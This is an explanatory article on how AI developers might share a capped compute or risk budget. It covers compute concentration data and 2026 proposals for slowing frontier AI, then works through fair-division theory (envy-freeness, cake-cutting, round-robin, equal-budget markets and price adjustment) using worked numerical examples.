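# Fair Allocation of Shared Compute or Risk Budgets Among AI Developers

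## What is being divided, and who decides

Fair allocation of compute is the problem of splitting a limited amount of computing power among several AI developers who all want more of it. Economists and mathematicians have long studied the general problem, called fair division, for goods such as land and inheritances. Developers may also share a risk budget, which is a cap on the estimated probability of catastrophe that a group, or one member of it, may cause in a given period. The developers are commercial rivals, some are in rival countries, and no authority has the power to assign shares to all of them.

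### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it with data and algorithms as one of the three technical inputs to AI. A chip running one laboratory's job is unavailable to everyone else, so compute has to be divided among developers in a way that data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, mostly do not. The paper also explains that a limit on compute is more practical than a limit on ideas because large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse customers, outsiders can count chips, and very few firms make the best ones.

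Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the computation that a finished model carries out each time someone uses it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of inference rises with the number of users, while a training run costs the same however many people later use the model. The distinction is less clear inside a laboratory, where models use inference to write code and generate data for developing their successors.

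Any agreed limit also needs a unit. The research group Epoch AI converts chips into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia processor. Its online database, *AI Chip Owners*, compares the peak number of simple 8-bit operations each chip can perform, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. A single number per chip is convenient but leaves out a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when compute on the 8-bit measure grew 2.6 times. Parties to a limit would have to agree on an exchange rate between chips before they could agree on shares, and each would have reason to favour a rate that makes its own fleet look small.

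### Who has it now

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%. The Chinese figure is the hardest to estimate because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total.

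Among companies, the ranking depends on whether one counts owners or users. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, which means that Google supplies one of its own closest competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five leading developers by use, in thousands of H100-equivalents in December 2025:

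| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

The intervals are too wide to say for certain whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead. The totals combine research, training and inference. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and half to serving users. These five do not account for most of the world's chips. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so a limit on frontier developers alone would leave out a lot of hardware.

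### Why anyone would impose a cap

A cap is the agreed total of compute or risk that all parties together may use in a period. A quota is one party's share of the cap. A permit is a quota, or a unit of a quota, that its holder may sell.

Physical scarcity already works somewhat like a cap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names three bottlenecks in chip production (advanced logic wafers, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory) and finds that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. Nobody agreed to this limit, though, and it rises as factories expand. Prices and long-term contracts mostly determine who gets the chips.

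A shared cluster is a clearer case. Several research groups, companies or governments pay for the same machines, the cluster's size sets the cap, and the partners need a rule for dividing its hours. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool their computing infrastructure in this way because none of them could afford to stay at the frontier alone. The members of such a pool would need a rule for dividing it as soon as the machines were running.

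The third motive is safety, which has gone from a marginal concern in the field to a central one within a few months. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They worried that AI systems that do AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They added that each company and each country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure makes a joint limit attractive, because a developer can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep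 up. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI also spoke in favour of slowing down, but competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

### Three decisions

Under a cap, somebody has to set the total, somebody has to divide it, and somebody has to enforce the division. "No central planner" can mean that nobody has the authority to do any one of these. On a shared cluster, only the division is unsettled, because the purchase of the machines fixes the total and the scheduling software enforces whatever split the partners choose. Among the United States, China and their companies, all three are unsettled. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China, and that Amodei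 has conceded that a limit both countries could verify may not be achievable.

The industry could make these decisions itself, but every developer has a stake in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves, and observes that Amodei proposes to slow a race his own company is currently winning. A limit that freezes present positions favors whichever company is ahead. This is a good reason to look closely at who sets the total and the shares, but not an argument against having a limit.

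A uniform percentage ceiling on compute use is a rule of division, because it gives companies allowances in proportion to the compute they already have. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a ceiling on the share of its compute that each company may spend on making its models more capable. By their rough estimate, a ceiling of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. The proposal lists no quotas, but on the December 2025 medians, 15% comes to about 261,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 92,000 for SpaceXAI. An equal split of the same total among the five developers would give each about 184,000.

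Setting each allowance as a percentage of a company's own fleet also leaves the total unfixed. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025. If its fleet tripled as well, its allowance would triple without reducing any other company's. Larsen and Dean assign the third decision, enforcement, to independent auditors who would check each company's logs of chip activity. On the proposal's companion website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic version of this check is too weak to verify a slowdown, and that further measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

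Within one country, the government can make these decisions itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government could require every company to devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. For the longer run, they prefer limiting risk directly, with a ceiling such as 1% existential risk per month for each company. Both schemes would set limits for each company but no total for all companies combined.

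As of early December 2026, no binding scheme for dividing a compute or risk cap among developers appears to be in force. The closest thing to a common American policy is the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that they centre on independent audits and internal controls. Audits can establish how a company handles its models, but they don't determine how much compute it gets.

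A developer can also comply fully with published safety frameworks and incident-reporting duties while using as many chips as it can buy. Export controls limit how many chips some buyers can get, but they are meant to keep chips from competing countries and do not divide an agreed total among the parties to it. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed itself to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. A waiting period of this kind slows development and is the same length whether a company has one million chips or two million, so nobody has to decide how to divide anything among developers.

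### What a share is worth

Comparing ways to divide a cap requires some account of what the parties want. Economists use utility, a number that represents how much a party values an outcome. Each party's utilities describe only its own preferences, and there is no common unit for comparing them between parties. Multiplying all of a developer's utilities by ten does not change what that developer would choose, so a higher number for one developer than for another does not show that the first is better off.

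Three kinds of preference cover most of the theory:

- *Linear.* A developer counts each unit of training compute as worth three units of inference compute, however much of either it already holds.
- *Fixed-proportion.* A developer needs two units of inference compute to serve the users of every unit of training compute, and any surplus of one without the other is useless to it.
- *Diminishing returns.* A developer's benefit grows with the square root of its compute, so it must go from 25 units to 100 to double that benefit from 5 to 10.

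Real training may fit none of these three patterns. If a competitive model takes a single run of 60 units, a quota of 50 may be worth very little and a quota of 60 a great deal. The fixed cost that Abecassis and colleagues describe is consistent with this. Where that cost is large, dividing a cap evenly could leave every party without a usable share.

A division is Pareto efficient if no change could benefit one party without hurting another. This standard rules out waste, but it is weak. Even giving everything to a single developer who always wants more is Pareto efficient, because any change would hurt that developer.

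### Three developers and 200 units

Suppose that developers A, B and C must share 100 units of training compute and 100 units of inference compute, under separate caps. Their preferences are linear. A is building a new model and values a unit of training compute at 3 and a unit of inference compute at 1. C has a popular product and values training compute at 1 and inference compute at 3. B values both at 1. Assume also that each developer cares only about its own share, although real rivals would probably care about each other's shares too.

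The obvious rule is equal division, which gives everyone 33.3 units of each kind. A's utility is 3 × 33.3 + 1 × 33.3 = 133.3. C's is the same, and B's is 66.7. B's lower figure is not a sign of unfair treatment, because each gets a third of its maximum utility: B would value all 200 units at 200, and A would value them at 400.

Equal division is nevertheless wasteful. If A gives C one unit of inference compute for one unit of training compute, A loses 1 and gains 3, and so does C. They can go on until A has no inference compute left and C no training compute:

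| Developer | Value of a training unit | Value of an inference unit | Utility under equal division | Utility after A and C trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 133.3 | 200 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 133.3 | 200 |

B has lost nothing, and the new division is Pareto efficient. But A and C could also trade at rates other than one for one. A gains at any rate above a third of a training unit per inference unit, and C gains at any rate below three. At two training units per inference unit, A gains 5 on each exchange and C gains 1; at half a training unit, A gains 0.5 and C gains 2.5. Both developers prefer any of these trades to no trade, and efficiency is no basis for choosing among the rates.

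## Envy-free and proportional division

B takes no part in the trades between A and C, but the rate they choose still affects how B's share compares with theirs. B counts a unit of either kind of compute as 1, so its own share, 33.3 units of each, is worth 66.7 to it. The table shows what A and C hold after trading as much as they can at three possible rates, and what B would think of those shares:

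| Training units A gets per inference unit | A's share | C's share | B's value for A's share | B's value for C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 training, 16.7 inference | 50 inference | 83.3 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 training | 66.7 inference | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| ½ | 50 training | 16.7 training, 66.7 inference | 50 | 83.3 |

At a rate of two for one, B would prefer A's share to its own, and at a half for one it would prefer C's. At every rate except one for one, either A or C ends up with more units than B, so only one for one leaves B with nothing to gain from a swap. Economists call a preference for someone else's share envy, without implying resentment. A rule against envy therefore gives a basis for choosing one for one, which efficiency did not.

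### Two tests

A division is envy-free if no party would rather have another's share than its own. If v(i, j) is the value that party i puts on party j's share, envy-freeness requires v(i, i) ≥ v(i, j) for every i and j. The economist Marc Fleurbaey credits the condition to Duncan Foley, who published it in 1967, and to Serge-Christophe Kolm.

A division is proportional if each of the n parties values its own share at 1/n or more of the whole, that is, if v(i, i) ≥ v(i, all)/n for every party i. A party can check this by looking only at its own share, but to check for envy-freeness it must look at everyone's.

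With additive utilities, where the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts, every envy-free division of the whole resource is also proportional. Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018), in *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*, give the short proof. Party i values its own share at least as much as each of the n shares, so adding up the n inequalities gives

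n × v(i, i) ≥ v(i, 1) + v(i, 2) + … + v(i, n) = v(i, all),

and dividing by n gives proportionality. The equals sign is where additivity comes in. Two developers who hold 50 units each but need 60 for a competitive model do not envy each other, yet each has far less than half the value of the whole.

With two parties, a proportional division is also envy-free, since a party that values its own share at half the total or more cannot value the other's share more highly. With three parties, a proportional division can leave envy. When A and C trade at two for one, B has exactly a third of its total of 200, while A gets 216.7 and C gets 150, both above the 133.3 that proportionality requires. The division is therefore proportional, but B still envies A.

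Equal division passes both tests, since nobody can envy a share identical to their own, but it is wasteful, as the gains from trade between A and C showed. Efficiency therefore has to be checked separately. The one-for-one trade produces a division that passes both tests and is also efficient. *Fair and Efficient Balanced Allocation for Indivisible Goods* (Kawase and Mahara, 2026) cites Hal Varian's proof that a market with equal budgets always leads to an envy-free and efficient division.

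### Cutting without a planner

If every chip-hour is equally useful, the parties can divide them by counting. Often, though, some hours are worth more to a developer than others. A developer may want a shared cluster in the months before a launch and care much less about it afterwards. Mathematicians call dividing such a resource cake-cutting, and represent the resource as a line that the parties can cut at any point.

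The classic procedure for two parties is divide-and-choose. Suppose A and C share one cluster for a year. A values each month from January to April at 2 and each later month at 1, for a total of 16. C values every month at 1, for a total of 12.

1. A cuts the year into two parts that it values equally. It cuts at the end of April, since four months at 2 and eight months at 1 both come to 8.
2. C takes the part it prefers, May to December, which is worth 8 of its 12.
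3. A keeps January to April, worth 8 of its 16.

Neither party envies the other, and neither had to reveal its values. An honest cutter is sure of getting half by its own valuation, whatever the other party does. But the two roles are not equally good. If C had cut at the end of June, A would have taken the first six months, worth 10 to it, and C would have had only half by its own valuation. Divide-and-choose is also not strategyproof, because a cutter who knows the other's preferences can exploit them. If A cut just before the end of June, C would choose the slightly longer second part and A would keep nearly 10.

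Three parties need a cleverer procedure, which Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number*, trace to John Selfridge and John Conway, who found it independently around 1960:

1. A cuts the year into three parts that it values equally.
2. B trims its favourite part until it is only as good as B's second favourite, and sets the trimming aside.
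3. C picks a part, then B, who must take the trimmed part if C has left it. A gets the last one.
4. Either B or C now holds the trimmed part. The other of those two cuts the trimming into three pieces it values equally. The holder of the trimmed part picks a piece first, then A, then the cutter.

The last step works because A cannot envy the holder of the trimmed part. Even with all of the trimming added back, that part would be worth only as much to A as the untrimmed part A already has. Aziz and Mackenzie call this relation domination. One party dominates another if it would not envy the other even if the other received everything still undivided.

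Procedures for larger groups build up dominations until some parties can leave with what they have and the rest divide the remainder. Theorists measure a procedure's length by how many questions the parties must answer, of the form "what is this stretch worth to you?" or "where would you cut to get a piece worth this much?" In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found a procedure that always ends, but the number of questions has no fixed limit, even for four parties. Aziz and Mackenzie found the first limit that depends only on the number of parties, n. It was a tower of six n's (n to the power n to the power n, and so on). For five developers, just three levels of the tower give a 2,185-digit number.

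That bound was for years the standard example of how impractical envy-free cake-cutting was, but it is now obsolete. In September, *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) reduced the number of questions to roughly 2ⁿ. In October, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) used random choices to reach an average that grows about as fast as n³⁰. In November, *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) proved that on the order of n⁶ log n questions are always enough, without randomness. Doubling the number of parties multiplies that bound by a little over 64, so the number of questions no longer grows explosively. These bounds omit constant factors, so they don't give the actual number of questions for five developers.

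Rivals without a common authority would also have to trust the procedure. In *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, Psomas (2026) writes that the 2016 solution is not widely understood among specialists, and admits to not understanding it either. Psomas used AI models to draft the proofs for a simpler procedure and checked them line by line. The new procedure fits in a few pages but needs more questions than Aziz's. That could be a good trade-off for parties who each want to check the rules themselves.

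Any of these procedures may give a developer many scattered stretches of time, which is inconvenient for a training run that needs one unbroken block. With three or more parties, an exactly envy-free division into single blocks always exists, but no finite procedure can guarantee finding it. A finite procedure can find an approximately envy-free one. Mackenzie (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, shows that making the approximation more precise takes little extra work for up to five parties and a lot for seven or more. The case of six is open.

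Proportional division into single blocks is much easier. Suppose four developers each mark the point that splits the year into two halves they value equally. They cut the year between the second and third marks. The two with the earlier marks share the first part by divide-and-choose, and the other two share the second. Each developer values their part at no less than half the year, so each ends up with at least a quarter by their own valuation. This method, due to Shimon Even and Azaria Paz, takes on the order of n log n questions for n developers (Hsu 2025, *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*). However, a developer may envy someone on the other side of the first cut.

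### Whole clusters

Some things can't be divided. If two developers want the same cluster and only one can have it, the other will envy the developer that gets it, and no procedure can prevent that. The usual response is to weaken the test to envy-freeness up to one item, which a division meets if, whenever one party envies another, removing some single item from the other's share would eliminate the envy.

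Round-robin picking achieves this. The parties fix an order and take turns choosing their favourite remaining item until none is left. Suppose that three developers divide six clusters, and each assigns values adding up to 100:

| Developer | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 | Cluster 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 44 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
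| C | 36 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

A, B and C take clusters 1, 2 and 3, in that order, in the first round and clusters 4, 5 and 6 in the second. A values its own pair at 52, B values its own at 34 and C values its own at 30. B values A's pair at 52 and C values it at 42, so both envy A. Without cluster 1, A's share would be worth 8 to B and 6 to C, so neither would envy A.

The argument is general. B picks before A's second turn, so B values its own first pick at least as much as A's second. B also values its second pick at least as much as A's third, and so on. Only A's first pick has no match, and the test excludes it.

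No assignment of these six clusters is fully envy-free. Two developers must go without cluster 1, and one of them must also go without cluster 2. That developer would need at least three of the remaining four clusters to make up for not having cluster 1. The other developer without cluster 1 would then have at most clusters 2 and 5, which all three developers value less together than cluster 1.

Envy-freeness up to one item is a weak guarantee when one item is worth far more than the others. Here, B has to overlook a cluster that makes up 44% of the total value. A stricter test, envy-freeness up to any item, requires the envy to disappear no matter which item is removed, even the least valuable. The round-robin result fails this test because B would still envy A if cluster 4 were removed from A's share. Moving cluster 4 from A to C produces a division that passes. A then has 40, B has 34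 and C has 36, so the division is also proportional. Only B still envies A, over a single cluster.

Whether such a division always exists is one of the main open questions in the field. One always exists for three parties with additive values. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) lists partial results for larger groups, such as four parties with at most nine goods, and reports a counterexample with three parties and eight goods whose values are not additive. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) gives a case with four parties and eight goods in which every division that passes the stricter test is wasteful.

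### Burdens and mixtures

A cap may come with duties, such as a list of mandatory safety tests that the developers must divide among themselves. For burdens, the inequalities in both definitions reverse. A division is envy-free if each developer finds its own load no more burdensome than anyone else's, and proportional if each bears at most 1/n of the burden that the whole list would impose on it. Envy-freeness up to one item means that any developer's envy of another would disappear if one test were removed from the envious developer's own load. Both definitions also require that every test be assigned, because otherwise a division that assigned none would satisfy them.

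Round-robin, in which parties take turns picking the least burdensome item left, works when there are only burdens but can fail when there are also goods. An example from Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues can be applied to two developers who both value a cluster at 2 and each of three tests at −3. The first developer picks the cluster, and they then take turns picking tests. The first ends up with a total of −1 from the cluster and one test, and the second with −6 from two tests. The second would still envy the first if we removed either one of the second's tests (−3 against −1) or the cluster (−6 against −3).

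Their remedy is to run the procedure twice. The developers first divide the tests, adding a dummy test worth zero so that each takes two. The first developer takes the dummy and one real test, for a total of −3, and the second takes two real tests, for a total of −6. They then divide the goods in reverse order. The second developer picks first and takes the cluster, which raises its total to −4. It still envies the first developer, but would not if one of its tests were removed.

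A settlement might cover whole clusters, divisible cloud time and tests all at once. Aziz, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Division with Indivisible Goods, Chores, and Cake*, proved that when utilities are additive, there is always a division in which a party envies another only up to one item, and only if the other holds no divisible part that the first party values. The idea is to use the divisible resource like money. Suppose A has cluster 1, B has clusters 2 and 5, and C has the rest, and there are also 12 units of cloud time that everyone values at 1 each. Giving 10 units to B and 2 to C removes all envy. With only 5 units, B gets them all and still envies A, but only over cluster 1.

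The table summarises what theorists know about indivisible items with additive utilities:

| Items | Envy-free up to one item | The same, with Pareto efficiency | Envy-free up to any item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Always exists | Always exists | Exists for three parties; open in general |
| Burdens | Always exists | Always exists | Can fail |
| Both | Always exists | Open | Can fail |

For goods, maximising the product of the parties' utilities gives a division that is both efficient and envy-free up to one item. No such simple rule works for burdens, and it was not known whether such a division always exists until Ryoga Mahara proved that it does in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025). The failures in the last column come from *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026).

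Lotteries can improve on these guarantees. Aziz, Bu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* that any such mixture can be divided by a lottery that is envy-free on average and always produces an outcome that is envy-free up to one item. This would reduce the advantage of picking first.

Mixtures are harder to divide when the resource is divisible and some parts of it are good for one party and bad for another. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) proves that in this case, with three or more parties, no procedure can guarantee a limit, based only on the number of parties, on the average number of questions it asks. This holds even if the parties accept an approximate answer. An envy-free division may still exist, but finding it may take arbitrarily many questions.

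### Why envy should count

The case for envy-freeness rests on three premises:

1. The parties have equal claims to whatever they are dividing.
2. There is no way to compare one party's utility with another's.
3. Each party cares only about its own share.

If A and B have equal claims and B would rather have A's share, B can object, because A has no better right to it. A cannot reply that it would benefit more, because that would require comparing their utilities. If B envies nobody and cares only about its own share, it has no reason to mind what A holds. But competing developers may care a great deal about what their rivals hold, in which case an envy-free division can still leave them with a grievance.

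The obvious objection to equal claims is that developers differ in size. In December 2025 OpenAI was using nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and it could argue that giving both an equal claim ignores what it has paid for. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made envy-freeness central to an account of economic equality, as the *Editors' Note* to an essay by Varian explains, but that account concerns people. A deeper objection is that the reasons for treating citizens as equals do not obviously apply to companies, whose sizes result from the choices of investors and customers.

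Defenders can reply that the test can account for unequal claims by dividing the value of each share by its holder's weight before comparing. A developer with a weight of 2 then envies one with a weight of 1 only if it values the other's share at more than half of its own. This is a good reply, but the weights have to be set by some other method. Some guarantees also weaken when weights are unequal. Aziz, Bu and colleagues note that a lottery cannot always satisfy both weighted envy-freeness on average and the weighted one-item test in every outcome.

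Because envy-freeness doesn't compare utilities, it can overlook disadvantages that a party didn't choose. Suppose that export controls force B to use worse software, so that it gets half as much done as A with every chip-hour. Equal shares leave no envy, because B would be just as slow with A's share, but B achieves less through no fault of its own. According to Fleurbaey, compensation aims to cancel the effects of such circumstances while leaving alone the differences for which the parties are responsible. On that view, B should get a larger share. The rival standard of equitability goes further and requires that every party get the same utility.

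However, utilities have no common unit, so B's 66.7 after the one-for-one trade does not mean that B is worse off than A or C with 200. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, point out that rescaling one party's utilities never affects envy-freeness but can break equitability. Under a rule that equalised reported utilities, a developer could gain by understating its own. Requiring everyone's values to add up to 100 would fix the scale, but only by convention. Hosseini and colleagues show that even then, with three or more parties, it can be impossible to satisfy the one-item versions of both standards together.

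This reply is convincing when utilities are the only evidence. It is weaker when the parties accept an outside measure, such as the number of safety tests a developer can complete per chip-hour. B could then show its handicap without mentioning utility, and the absence of envy would be a poor reason to reject its claim.

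## Markets with equal budgets

A and C could trade at many efficient rates, but only a one-for-one trade left B without envy. A market with equal budgets arrives at that rate through prices. Each developer gets one token, which buys compute and has no other use. Each kind of compute has the same token price for everyone, and each developer spends its token on whatever it likes best. At the right prices, their purchases add up to exactly the compute available, and those purchases are the division. Economists call this competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) traces it to Foley's 1967 work and Varian's 1974 paper.

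It is a special case of the Fisher market, which the economist Irving Fisher proposed in 1891. Buyers in a Fisher market have fixed budgets, possibly unequal, and spend them on divisible goods in fixed supply. Prices and purchases are in equilibrium if they meet three conditions:

1. No buyer spends more than its budget.
2. Each buyer gets the share it likes best among those it can afford.
3. Everything with a positive price sells out.

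### Prices for the three developers

A developer with linear preferences spends only where it gets the most value per token. This rule is enough to find the prices that A, B and C face, given that they have three tokens in total.

Training and inference compute must have the same price per unit. If training were cheaper, A and B would each spend their whole token on it, so the 100 training units would cost at least two tokens, or 0.02 each. At most one token would be left for the 100 inference units, or 0.01 each. Training would then be more expensive, which contradicts the assumption. If inference were cheaper, B and C would each spend their whole token on it, and the same contradiction would follow. Since the three tokens buy 200 units at a single price, each unit costs 0.015 tokens.

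At that price, A's token buys 66.7 units of training compute and C's buys 66.7 units of inference compute. B likes every mix equally, but the market clears only if B takes the remaining 33.3 units of each. The utilities are 200 for A, 66.7 for B and 200 for C, the same as after the one-for-one trade.

### Why nobody envies and nothing is wasted

A and B have the same budget and face the same prices, so B could have bought A's share. B bought its favourite of the shares it could afford, so it does not prefer A's. The same reasoning applies to every pair of developers, so the division is envy-free.

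This proof assumes that each party treats the prices as fixed and buys its true favourite (price-taking). A party that buys something else to move the prices may end up preferring another's share. The proof also assumes, as in the previous section, that each party cares only about its own share (self-regarding preferences).

To show that the market division is efficient, suppose another division made A better off and nobody worse off. Because A takes prices as given, its new share must cost more than one token, or A would have bought it already. The new shares of B and C must cost at least one token each. If either cost less, its recipient could have bought it, spent the change on more compute, and been better off than it is now. The three new shares would therefore cost more than three tokens in total. All the available compute costs exactly three tokens, so the new division would need more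 compute than exists.

This proof assumes self-regarding preferences because it measures B's position by B's share alone. If developers fear one another's training runs, leaving some compute unused might benefit all of them, a possibility the proof does not account for. *On Stability and Learning of Competitive Equilibrium in Generalized Fisher Market Models* (Datar, 2025) shows how to compute an equilibrium when buyers care about their competitors' shares, provided that their preferences meet certain conditions, but such an equilibrium need not be efficient.

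### The Eisenberg–Gale programme

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that the equilibrium is also the solution to a single maximisation problem. With Bᵢ for party i's budget and uᵢ for its utility, the problem is to

maximise B₁ log u₁ + B₂ log u₂ + … + Bₙ log uₙ,

on condition that nobody hands out more of any resource than there is. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PDHCG*, give the conditions under which this works: utilities must be continuous, never negative, free of increasing returns, and proportional to scale, so that doubling a share doubles its value. Linear and fixed-proportion preferences both qualify.

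In problems of this kind, each limit has a multiplier, which measures how much the maximum would rise if the limit were one unit looser. Here the multipliers are the prices. Let vᵢⱼ be the value that party i puts on a unit of resource j. One more unit of j raises party i's term in the sum by about Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ. At the maximum, this figure must be the same for everyone who holds some of resource j, because otherwise moving a little from one holder to another would increase the sum. Call the common figure pⱼ. For anyone who holds none of resource j, the figure is pⱼ or less. So

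Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ ≤ pⱼ, with equality if party i holds some of resource j.

Dividing both sides by pⱼ and rearranging gives vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ uᵢ/Bᵢ. So party i holds only the resources that give it the most value per token, as a buyer with linear preferences would. Multiplying by the amount held and summing over all resources shows that party i's share costs exactly Bᵢ tokens. The multipliers are therefore equilibrium prices.

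In the example, an extra unit of training compute adds 3/200 = 0.015 to the sum if A gets it and 1/66.7 = 0.015 if B does. It would add only 1/200 = 0.005 if C got it, so C holds none.

The units of utility also do not matter, because multiplying all of A's utilities by ten only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms and leaves the best division unchanged. With equal budgets, maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of utilities. That product is about 2.67 million at the equilibrium, 2.17 million if A and C trade at two for one, and 1.19 million under equal division. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the same product when every party would get zero utility if bargaining failed.

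### Finding the prices without a planner

A central computer could solve the programme, but it would need everyone's values. In the nineteenth century, the economist Léon Walras proposed an alternative called tâtonnement (French for "groping"). Somebody announces prices, buyers say what they would buy, and the price of each resource rises if demand exceeds supply and falls if supply exceeds demand.

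Suppose the process starts with training priced at 0.016 and inference at 0.014. A asks for 62.5 units of training, while B and C each ask for 71.4 units of inference. Inference is oversubscribed, so its price rises and the price of training falls. As soon as training becomes cheaper than inference, B moves its whole token to training, which is then oversubscribed instead. If the adjustments have a fixed size, the prices can keep oscillating around 0.015.

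Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, proved that if the adjustments are small enough, prices quickly come close to equilibrium and stay close, and that smaller adjustments bring them closer. Chen, Jiang and So (2025), in *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium*, improved the procedure by adjusting prices in response to predicted excess demand rather than the excess demand just observed. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes roughly a hundred times as many steps with the ordinary method and ten times as many with theirs. They also found a way to calculate the exact prices once the approximate ones are close enough, so the process ends after finitely many steps.

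For burdens such as safety tests, prices are payments. Each developer must earn a set number of tokens by taking on tests, and a test that nobody wants has to pay more. Simple price adjustment can move these payments ever further from equilibrium. An earlier remedy required each payment to respond to the demand for all the tests. Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* that changing each payment by a percentage, instead of a fixed amount, restores convergence even when each payment responds only to the demand for its own test.

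Parties can also do without announced prices. In proportional-response bidding, every round has three steps:

1. Each party divides its token among the resources as bids.
2. Each resource goes to the bidders in proportion to their bids.
3. For the next round, each party divides its token in proportion to the utility it has just received from each resource.

If all three developers start by bidding half a token on each kind of compute, the first round is an equal division. A gets 100 of its 133.3 utility from training, so it bids three-quarters of its token on training in the second round:

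| Round | A's bid on training | A's bid on inference | A's training units | A's inference units | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 166.7 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 186.7 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 64.3 | 2.4 | 195.2 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 65.9 | 0.8 | 198.4 |

C's bids mirror A's, and B keeps bidding half its budget on each. This also solves the problem of B's indifference, because B ends up with the right mix without anyone telling it which to choose.

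No developer has to reveal its values, although its bids give others a good idea of them. The developers don't have to update their bids at the same time either. Kolumbus, Levy and Nisan (2023) proved in *Asynchronous Proportional Response Dynamics* that prices still converge if an adversary decides who may update in each round, as long as everyone gets a turn within some fixed number of rounds. Whether prices still converge when messages arrive late is an open question.

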